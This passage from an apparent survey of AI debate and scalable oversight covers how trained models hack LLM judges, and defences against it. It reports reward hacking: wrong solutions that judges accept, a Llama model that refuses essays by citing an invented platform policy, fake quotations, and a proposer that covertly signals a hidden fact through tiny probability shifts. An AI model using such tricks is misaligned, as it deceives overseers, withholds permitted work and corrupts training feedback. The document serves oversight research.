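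Screening out suspicious text can't replace this kind of checking. When Wang trained models against judges of mathematics, the hacks were ordinary wrong solutions with nothing odd for a filter to catch.

### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's self-play experiment, a model learned to satisfy its own judgments without becoming more accurate, even though the judge's prompt included an instruction to solve each problem independently. The model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the problems were grade-school mathematics. By the end, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, although the same model solved 93% of the problems when it worked on them without seeing an answer.

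Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which a judge shown an answer assesses how plausible it looks instead of working out the answer itself. The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were neatly set out and shorter on average than those that had fooled it before, but their arithmetic was wrong. They also fooled judges not used in training. A Gemma judge accepted 76% of the original model's wrong answers and 92% of the trained model's.

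Zhou then compared several ways of judging the trained model's answers:

| How the judge decides | Problems in the test | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the answer it reads | 1,319 | 90.6% |
| Scores the answer after an instruction to recompute it | 128 | 71.9% |
| Three judges from different families must all accept | 1,319 | 55.2% |
| Writes its own answer first, then compares | 128 | 1.2% |
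| Solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1,319 | 1.0% |

In the last two rows, the judge accepts only if its own answer matches the proposer's. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

FPR ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on problems the proposer got wrong)

Here the limit is about 7%. The judge told to recompute accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate, so if it did work out a solution, the answer it was reading must have influenced it.

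This method can also prevent hacking during training. When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the judge's independent solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% on the same problems. But these runs had only two rounds of training, and the model's accuracy hardly changed, so they don't show that a model can learn much from this reward.

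The comparison also changed more than the order of the judge's steps. Once the judge has written its own answer, the verdict depends only on whether the solution's answer matches it, so a persuasive solution can no longer sway the verdict. The judge that solved the problem first may also have been given more computation, which could explain some of the improvement. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model, Zhou allowed the independent solver 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge 256.

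### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Zhou's judge was far better at the problems than the model it judged, whose answer format left little room for reasoning. Debate is meant for cases where the judge is weaker than the models it judges and may have no good answer of its own to commit to.

In Zhou's programming experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem and a judge selected among them. Zhou measured how far the judge's pass rate exceeded the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, this gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23, but it rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

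Suppose the judge solves a problem eight times and the proposer is rewarded by the share of those answers that match its own. The average reward for any answer is then the probability that the judge gives it, so the proposer does best by giving the judge's most common answer. If the judge is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the proposer learns the wrong answer. If the judge's wrong answers are scattered, with none above 10%, the right answer still gets the highest average reward. A judge that is usually wrong can therefore provide a useful reward, but this reward can't train the proposer to be more accurate than the judge's most common answer.

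In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate made the proposer more accurate than its judge. A matching rule would have pulled the proposer back towards the judge's answers and left the critic with nothing to influence. Relying on its own solution also changes the kind of mistake a judge makes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the stronger judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, except when they saw no argument from either debater and relied on their own derivation.

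A judge could instead commit to an answer on the disputed step before reading the proposer's defence. In the letter-typing problem, for example, the judge might be unable to count all the orders but able to decide whether letter 9 might have been typed before lunch. This would keep the judge independent while still using the critic to reduce the problem to one the judge can solve. Zhou's experiments had no critic, so they don't test this combination.

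### Judges that reason for longer

A judge might also resist persuasion better if it reasoned at length before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general instructions, which have no single correct answer. The researchers treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained other models against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from the large model's examples.

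Every model trained against an immediate-scoring judge ended up hacking it. The judge's scores approached the maximum while the large model's scores fell. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor grading criteria written by the large model prevented it.

With the reasoning judges, the large model's scores kept rising too, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama model trained this way, they found that it had learned to refuse requests. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it said that platform policy forbade writing text, added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy banning exactly that kind of essay. It used this strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected.

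The large model gave these refusals high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its prompt to warn against the pattern. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Simple tricks had therefore failed against the reasoning judges for long enough that the Llama model found one that worked on several judges. The large model's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

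A judge's score on a fixed test poorly predicted how well it worked in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the large model slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But the large model's scores fell for models trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge and rose for the Llama model trained against the reasoning judge.

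Liu and colleagues trained without a critic. A critic could easily point out that nobody had forbidden the essay, so this trick might not work in a debate. The invented policy resembles the fake reviews that Kenton and colleagues' single-player model wrote, which disappeared once a real critic was present.

### Human and model judges

The clearest comparison between people and weaker models as judges is the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which debate helped people but had mixed effects on models. Different starting points complicate the comparison. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, which left people a lot of room to improve, while the commercial models all began above 84%. People gained more from the debate but still finished at 57.6%, well below where those models started.

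To put the models in a similar position, Carro and colleagues prompted them to hold either a true or a false belief. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it was given. With true beliefs its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%, and with false ones it fell from 13% to 8%. This could be stubbornness, but the model may just have been following its prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, improving from 4% to 20% when it began with a false belief. Even without an assigned belief, the small Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72% to 48% after reading debates.

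Human judges can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges read debates in which one side's arguments played on a cognitive bias. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies chose that side in 2 of 8 cases, while the others chose it in 119 of 188 (63%). This fits the idea that checking protects a judge, but eight cases is a very small sample, and judges who look for inconsistencies may differ from the rest in other ways.

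### Quotations checked against the source

Software can check some claims without understanding them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Whenever a debater quoted the story, a program searched for the exact words and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations.

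After three rounds, human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Removing the quotations lowered model judges' accuracy because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Showing model judges only the quotations raised their accuracy well above their accuracy with the full debate, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one.

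The check worked less well when the judge had to apply it. Some model judges believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions. The program would be safer if it deleted such quotations before the judge read the debate. In debates about mathematics, the same program could compare the critic's quotations with the proposer's solution and remove invented ones like those that fooled Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. This would stop invented quotations from fooling the judge, however long training lasted.

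Verifying a quotation guarantees only that the words appear in the source, not that they mean what the debater says, that the surrounding text supports the same reading, or that the source is true. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a debate in which both debaters quote real passages from a story, though at most one of their answers is right. They disagree about whether a family is travelling through space to colonise planets or to make money. One debater quotes a character who looks forward to building a community and having many children, and the other quotes a grandfather boasting about his fortune.

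An opponent can respond to a selective quotation by quoting what it leaves out, but only if the opponent finds the passage and still has a turn to use it. When human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations. Claims that something is absent from the text are even harder to check, because a quotation can disprove them but not prove them. In the debate about the family, for example, one side says the story mentions no financial motive.

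### A calibrated judge

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration matters when the judge's confidence is the reward, because an overconfident judge rewards a weak argument almost as much as a strong one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge. It also agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser argued for the right answer only half the time. They fine-tuned it on human judges' decisions from earlier experiments, which made it more accurate and better calibrated.

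They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates before this judge. Over training, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the number of quoted words in the debaters' speeches rose by 96%. What the debaters learned also worked on an untrained GPT-4o judge. Across stages of training, their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For models trained as lone advisers, the correlation was only 0.51, and the judge became no more accurate. Debaters and advisers faced the same calibrated judge, so this difference must come from having an opponent.

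The advisers' results also show that calibration can fail when the writer changes. Before the advisers were trained, the judge sided with the Llama advisers only 36% of the time instead of the expected 50%, possibly because it had learned from transcripts written by people and GPT-4. Training a debater changes its writing in a similar way, so calibration can make the reward more precise at the start but doesn't prevent hacking later.

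### Updating the judge during training

If a judge fails because the debaters' writing has changed, one remedy is to keep retraining the judge on their new writing. This requires someone to identify the wrong verdicts, which raises the same difficulty that led Irving and colleagues to freeze their judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that human preference data is still necessary because signals that models generate themselves often fail to produce a reliable judge. It also warns that the judge and the model may settle into a new, less visible form of hacking.

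Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, avoid retraining. Their method keeps the reward model fixed and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response for the listed habits:

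reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalised habits

The program drops a penalty once the habit stops appearing. Without penalties, about 60% of replies in a counselling task eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story in a writing task contained the word "galactic".

In the counselling task, the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 without penalties and fell to 3.39 late in training. With penalties it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The writing task showed the same pattern. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but that alone did not prevent hacking, and adding evolving penalties still improved the results.

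These penalties delayed hacking for at least the 200 steps of the experiment. They suit habits that recur across many responses, such as the critic calling flaws irrefutable. They are less suited to a wrong step in one solution, because finding it requires the mathematical checking that the judge failed to do. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than updating a reward model to keep working as models improve, because the critic improves along with the proposer. No experiment has compared the two directly.

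### Panels of judges

A majority vote can correct a judge's random mistakes. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, taking the majority of three verdicts from the same GPT-4-Turbo judge raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points in debates. It did not improve accuracy on transcripts of a lone adviser, where the judge's errors were presumably more systematic.

A panel is much less useful when its members make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels scored only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their errors. Zhou's strict panel, which accepted an answer only when all three judges did, accepted 55% of wrong answers. It would have accepted 47% if the judges' errors had been independent. The strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points. This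 rule also made the panel reject more right answers, and it accepted only about 64% of them.

Training against a panel makes this worse, because the model learns what all the members will accept. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure on grade-school mathematics. Several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy fell.

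Panels of people did better in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. With votes weighted by confidence, their group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of models made no significant gain from debate under any voting rule, and seven judges did no better than three. Letting the models discuss the debate helped only when the panel mixed different models. Among copies of one model, a lone correct judge abandoned its answer more often than a lone incorrect judge corrected its own. None of these panels faced debaters trained against them. The evidence so far suggests that panels reduce noise and may delay hacking but don't prevent it.

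### Varying the grading criteria

When a judge grades against a rubric, a model can learn an easy way to satisfy recurring criteria, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary because "well organised" is always in the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the rubric less predictable by ignoring a random share of each question's criteria at each training step. The judge grades all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

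They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure progress on separate questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, the results were:

| Criteria dropped | Peak score from stronger judge | Fall from peak by step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 16.4 points |

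Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Its advantage over ordinary training lasted through two full passes over the data, but on medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

The mathematics helps to explain why the effect is limited. If each criterion has probability f of being dropped, an answer's average lead over the others in its group is (1 − f) times its lead under the full list, and the training algorithm then rescales the scores, which removes this common factor. A trick that raises the full score is therefore still rewarded on average, but the reward is noisier if the trick depends on a single criterion. An answer that is better on many criteria keeps most of its lead whichever ones remain. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

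Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, which improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size. In the mathematics debates, the judge decides only whether the final answer is right, so it has no criteria to drop. The method could be more useful in debates about open-ended work, where a judge may need a list of criteria.

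### Audits with known answers

The periodic checks on known answers that Wells and colleagues suggested are audits. An audit doesn't change the reward, so it only detects hacking. Its value depends on how the developer responds, such as by stopping the run or returning to an earlier version of the model. The audit answers must also stay out of the reward, or the audit would measure only how well the model had learned those questions.

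An audit needs more questions than one might expect, because only wrong answers provide information about the false-positive rate. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, 100 questions yield about 25 wrong answers. With a true false-positive rate of 33%, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 25) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percentage points in either direction. Four hundred questions would halve it. An audit of 100 questions could therefore miss the early stages of hacking.

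The audit questions should also be about as hard for the proposer as the questions that matter. The judge–truth gap (pass rate minus accuracy) can never exceed the proposer's error rate, so it will be small on easy questions even if the judge is easy to fool. Zhou measured a gap of 0.74 when the model could barely reason and got most problems wrong, and 0.09 when it could reason and got most of them right. On a test of common misconceptions that the model already handled well, the pass rate was not inflated, so a developer who audited the judge only on that test would have concluded that it was sound.

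Each training run also needs its own audit, because one run without judge hacking is weak evidence that the next will be free of it. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a Gemma model, the model hacked the judge in three of five runs, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

For open-ended work without known answers, a developer might use a stronger model for the audit, as Yang and colleagues did. Their stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, revealed a decline that the training judge had missed. It cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the stronger model gave its highest scores to a model that had learned to refuse, and only reading the outputs exposed the failure.

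## Protocols with proofs, and what they assume about the judge

Independent answers, panels and audits make a judge harder to fool, but none comes with a guarantee. Some theorists have tried to provide one by designing debate rules under which giving the right answer is provably the best strategy. Their proofs assume that the judge is right about the small questions at the end of a debate, so the rules can make a flawed judge safe only to the extent that they tolerate errors on those questions.

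### What the proofs guarantee

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes a single step, which uses a software library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can now settle the debate by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the program.

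Debates that narrow the dispute in this way are called recursive. Theorists model the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. A guarantee usually has two parts. Completeness means a proposer with the right answer can win whatever the critic does. Soundness means a critic that plays well can beat a proposer with the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge capable only of short checks can decide any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however many steps that takes.

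In these proofs, the oracle's answers define the truth. Buhl and colleagues make this explicit with an imagined process, M, that follows every possible line of argument and puts every final question to the judge. M would take far too long to run, so debate is used to reach its conclusion faster. A developer therefore has to show both that debate gives the same answers as M and that M's answers are true. The theorems cover only the first part. If the judge holds a false belief that affects the final questions, M reaches a false conclusion, and a debate that satisfies the theorem will reward the proposer for agreeing with that conclusion.

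Judge hacking exploits this second part. Suppose each claim splits into ten parts, all of which must hold, and the debate goes four levels deep, giving 10,000 possible final questions. If all the parts are true but the judge would wrongly reject 1% of those at the last level, it would get 100 final questions wrong. A critic that can predict the judge's errors and choose where the debate goes needs to reach only one of those 100 questions to defeat a right answer.

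The judge can also answer every final question correctly while the argument's conclusion is wrong. Buhl and colleagues point out that a proposer could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument. Each part may be true under its own definition even though the whole argument is invalid, and a judge who sees only the last question cannot notice the change. Letting the critic cross-examine the proposer about other parts can expose the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate, described below, has no rule that allows this.

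### Obfuscated arguments

The 2018 proof assumes that debaters can find every flaw, however well hidden. Real debaters can't, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described the consequence, which had already come up in experiments with people.

Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes of similar size. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them efficiently on an ordinary computer. The proposer divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can tell from the fast test that one of the ten claims is false, but the critic can only guess which one. The proposer then divides the range the critic chose into ten, and so on. After six levels, the critic has one chance in a million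 of still being in the right range. Eventually the judge correctly confirms that a particular number is not a factor, and the proposer wins with a false claim.

A better judge would not help, because this one made no mistake. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem with a protocol in which the debaters write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. In the software example, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Writing all of this out loses much of the efficiency that makes recursive debate attractive.

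### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a different solution. The protocol keeps the recursion but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. The proposer becomes a prover, and the critic becomes an estimator, which only gives probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
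2. The prover declares that probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the answers to the parts.
4. The prover gains if the new probabilities contradict the earlier one in the direction it predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. The estimator's reward is the opposite of the prover's.
5. The prover chooses one part, and the debate returns to step 2 with that part as the claim.
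6. At the last level, the judge answers the remaining question, and this answer takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The prover's reward at each level is

reward = w × s × (v − p)

where p is the estimator's earlier probability and s is +1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The value v is 1 or 0. Until the last level, it is a random draw from what the estimator's new probabilities imply. At the last level, it is the judge's answer. The weight w grows from level to level and is 1 at the end.

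Suppose a report's conclusion depends on ten experiments all being sound. Both debaters know that one experiment used a contaminated sample, but neither knows which. The judge can have one experiment repeated. In an ordinary recursive debate, the critic has to name the bad experiment, so a prover defending the false conclusion wins nine times in ten.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each experiment a 90% chance of being sound. These figures are consistent because exactly one of the ten experiments is bad, so the prover earns nothing at that level. The prover then picks an experiment and claims that 90% is too low. It earns 0.1 if the experiment is sound, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 otherwise. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and claiming that 90% is too high also averages zero. The false argument no longer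 earns the prover a reward on average, although nobody has found the flaw.

### The stability condition

The drawback appears when all ten experiments are sound. A dishonest estimator can still give the same probabilities as before, and an honest prover then earns only 0.1 at the last level, or 0.01 with a hundred experiments. The estimator makes a true argument look almost like an obfuscated one by spreading one large error over many parts.

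The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable. Suppose each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the answer to the whole claim is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. For simple rules like those below, ρ is the number of parts that support the conclusion divided by the number that must be wrong to overturn it.

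| Claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 experiments are sound | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| Most of 11 studies support a drug, and 6 do | 1 of 6 | 6 |
| Most of 12 studies support a drug, and 8 do | 2 of 8 | 4 |

If each of the 12 studies has a 5% chance of being wrong, the last conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. That worst case arises when errors come in pairs. If the errors are independent, the chance is about 6% or less.

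When a stable argument exists and the prover knows the answers to its parts, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. Soundness does not require stability, so even with obfuscated arguments, a prover that is right on a fraction a of the questions earns at most about a/ρ^(d+1) against a good enough estimator. Unstable arguments therefore lose whether true or false, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and three additional authors found and fixed the error in the July 2026 revision.

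The result is demanding. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256. A corollary gives the prover's accuracy after ideal training. For 95% accuracy in this case, both conditions must hold on all but about one question in 25,600. The computation the estimator needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers at every step, so it shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give developers a way to build one.

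A mathematical proof usually fails if any one of its steps fails, so a proof with 20 steps has a ρ of 20. The guarantee is therefore a poor fit for competition mathematics, the subject of the main debate-training experiments. It suits conclusions that draw on many pieces of evidence, none decisive. The paper suggests using a proof checker such as Lean to verify the mathematical parts and debate for the rest.

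### Training small models on the protocol

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. The prover and estimator were separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and they debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models acted as judge. Training updated the estimator after every round of debates and the prover after every fifth, consistent with the recommendation in the theory to let the estimator adapt before each change to the prover. The prover's training also included a KL penalty.

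Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the parts had little to do with the claim above them, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

The prover in Guan and Hou's experiments seems simply to have failed to learn. Its KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, and a run of 100 iterations updated it at most 20 times. Guan and Hou conclude instead that the agents fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or ending in uninformative play, but a prover that has barely changed has not learned to exploit anything.

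Guan and Hou also changed the rewards in their experiment. In the theorem, the judge answers only the last question, and the estimator's reward is the opposite of the prover's. In the experiment, they had the judge label the intermediate claims too, and trained the estimator to match those labels. This should have made the estimator's job easier, so its lack of progress is probably due more to weak models or noisy labels than to the protocol's incentives.

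The models also did not meet the theorem's conditions. The parts have to determine the answer to the whole claim, which unrelated parts cannot do, and the prover has to know the parts' answers. Guan and Hou accept that their results do not refute the theory. They also call the failures structural and not a matter of scale, but three small models trained briefly can't establish that. The experiment does illustrate a gap in the theory, which proves that a good equilibrium exists but not that ordinary training will reach it. For a fairer test, Guan and Hou propose training the estimator until it is well calibrated before the two models compete, and testing for obfuscation only once learning is stable.

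### Letting the critic reject fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with simpler rules. The proposer splits its claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. The critic can object that the split is too sensitive, meaning its ρ exceeds an agreed limit, and if the objection is correct, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a part at random and the debate continues there. At the end, the judge checks the proposer's answer.

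The critic doesn't have to know where the flaw is. If the proposer says that 8 of 12 studies support a drug, and it is false that most of them do, then at least 2 of the 8 answers are wrong. A random choice among the 8 finds a wrong one with probability at least 1/4. For other ways of combining answers, the critic can calculate how often to pick each one so that the chance of finding a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ. Over three levels with ρ = 4, each debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim, and 293 debates would catch it with at least 99% probability. Checking every answer would require 12³ = 1,728 final questions.

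This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question, not just on average, and because honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that treats the judge as a black box cannot succeed with substantially fewer than ρ^d questions to the judge if the argument has no more robust form.

The sensitivity in the title is to wrong answers from the proposer. The judge is still assumed to be an oracle that never errs, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. In a single debate, a right answer always wins, but a wrong one may win 63 times in 64. The gap in average reward between them (TPR − FPR) can therefore be as small as 0.016, compared with 0.08 in the earlier example of a harsh judge.

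If the judge errs at random on 1% of final questions, a right answer loses 1% of its debates and a wrong one loses at least 2.5%. Training still favours the right answer, but a developer who rejected any answer that lost even one of 293 debates would reject about 95% of right answers. Systematic errors do more damage. If the proposer can place all its false answers where the judge is sure to accept them, a wrong answer loses no more often than a right one, and repeating the debate doesn't help.

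People also have to agree on how the parts combine. Li and colleagues assume that human judgement can easily verify the combination, but a majority of 12 studies is weak evidence if most of them reused the same data. A judge who accepts a bad rule for combining the studies can reach a wrong verdict even if every study passes inspection. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that debate may not work because existing protocols have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

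### Errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that the judge is systematically wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Such errors are a realistic worry because human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic mistakes, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias*.

Irving's remedy lets the critic choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and rewrite the judge's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can then win only with an argument that would survive any errors in up to that fraction of the judge's answers.

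Suppose ε lets the critic rewrite the judge's answer about one of the 12 studies. If 8 studies support the drug, the critic can reduce the count to 7, which is still a majority, so the proposer wins. If 7 support it, the critic can reduce the count to 6, and the proposer loses even though its claim was true.

The post does not say what to report in that case, but a developer could extend the rule by running two debates, one in which the proposer defends the claim and one in which it defends the opposite. If one side survives the critic's changes, the protocol reports that answer. If neither does, it reports "uncertain", because the judge's possible errors could flip the result. In this example, it would report "uncertain" for a count of 6 or 7 supporting studies and a definite answer for any other count. The drawback is that when the result is "uncertain", a right answer would earn no more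 reward in training than a wrong one.

The fraction ε also depends on which questions are counted, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers both the questions people ordinarily face and the final questions that trained debaters produce. A judge could be wrong about 1% of ordinary questions but nearly all the final ones, if training had taught the debaters to steer towards that 1%. If no question becomes more than c times as common in debates as it ordinarily is, the judge errs on at most c × ε of the final questions. With ε at 1%, that bound is 10% when c is 10, but when c is 100 it is 100%, which is useless. A developer can observe the final questions, but would still need to know how often the judge gets them wrong.

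In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε on questions whose true answers are unknown. Irving replied that larger expert teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, which Irving conceded "isn't amazing". The second method finds roughly the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, but it doesn't show that the judge's real error rate is below that value.

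Wei Dai's other objection, that any one topic is a tiny share of all possible questions, is harder to answer. If ε is 1% of everything people might ask, the critic can rewrite the answers about all 12 studies and use almost none of its allowance. Nearly every debate would then end in "uncertain". Measuring ε on the questions relevant to one debate avoids this, but requires the much stronger assumption that the judge's errors don't cluster by topic, as human biases often do.

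The list of questions to rewrite is also far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic before the debate and asking it, question by question, whether it would override the judge. Resetting the copy each time keeps its choices consistent, and sampling questions shows whether it stays within ε. However, the copy would need to work out its whole strategy in advance.

### What a wrong verdict costs the learner

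Most of this theory assumes that debaters already know how to win. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that have to learn what persuades the judge. In each round, the debaters receive a question, the proposer answers it, and the two sides argue. They then see the verdict but never the true answer. The paper measures success by how few of the proposer's answers are wrong.

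Suppose the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a faultless judge. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could therefore lead to on the order of a thousand mistakes, whereas a hundred wrong labels would lead to a few hundred at most. In these worst cases, the errors fall where they do the most harm, so an average judge may do less damage, but errors that debaters have searched for are closer to the worst case.

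Another result concerns critics that don't try to win. In one constructed example, the same question comes up in every round. One of the proposer's two possible arguments leads the judge to the truth whatever the critic replies, while the other lets the critic's reply decide the verdict. A proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the second argument will keep both forever, and win every debate, if the critic's replies happen to support it. Such a critic still counts as optimal if the goal is only to limit its losses in the worst case, because an unbeatable proposer would defeat any critic in every round. Lechner and colleagues fix this by penalizing the critic only for losing debates it could have won. A critic trained on its average reward would also have reason to attack here, so the example shows a problem with a common mathematical objective more than with debate training in practice.

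They also construct a class of judges for which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating ones are wrong at most once. Cooperating here means that both debaters sincerely try to minimise mistakes. Debate exists because developers can't assume that debaters will do this, and the theorem doesn't provide a reward that would make them do it.

### When the verdict is right

A protocol can protect the verdict and still leave a debater free to influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a form of the 2024 protocol in which the proposer reports a probability for each step of a long computation. The critic may challenge any report, and the judge then checks it by sampling. Because samples vary, the rules have to tolerate small errors.

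The proposer can use this tolerance to send a message by shifting every report slightly up if some hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false. In the most robust computations considered, shifts of up to about 1/2,400 are safe and change the proposer's chance of winning by less than 1.4 percentage points. The information revealed grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. Ignoring constant factors, shifts of that size would reveal the fact after about 6 million steps.

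Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The proposer can establish that it is, while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. Their theorem measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden fact, and doesn't show that the judge comes to believe anything false. They mention the possibility of distorting beliefs only in a footnote, as an alternative aim. The verdict is correct, so choosing evidence this way isn't judge hacking, but it could lead to judge hacking later, for instance if the same judge had to decide who should pay for the repairs.

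The paper's partial remedy lets the critic challenge the average error over the last W steps, which exposes a constant shift too small to notice in any one report. By the paper's formula, W must exceed 256 to catch shifts in the range that was previously safe for the debater, and the judge has more to check as W grows. A debater that alternated its shifts in a prearranged pattern could still keep the average near zero.

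### What must hold in training

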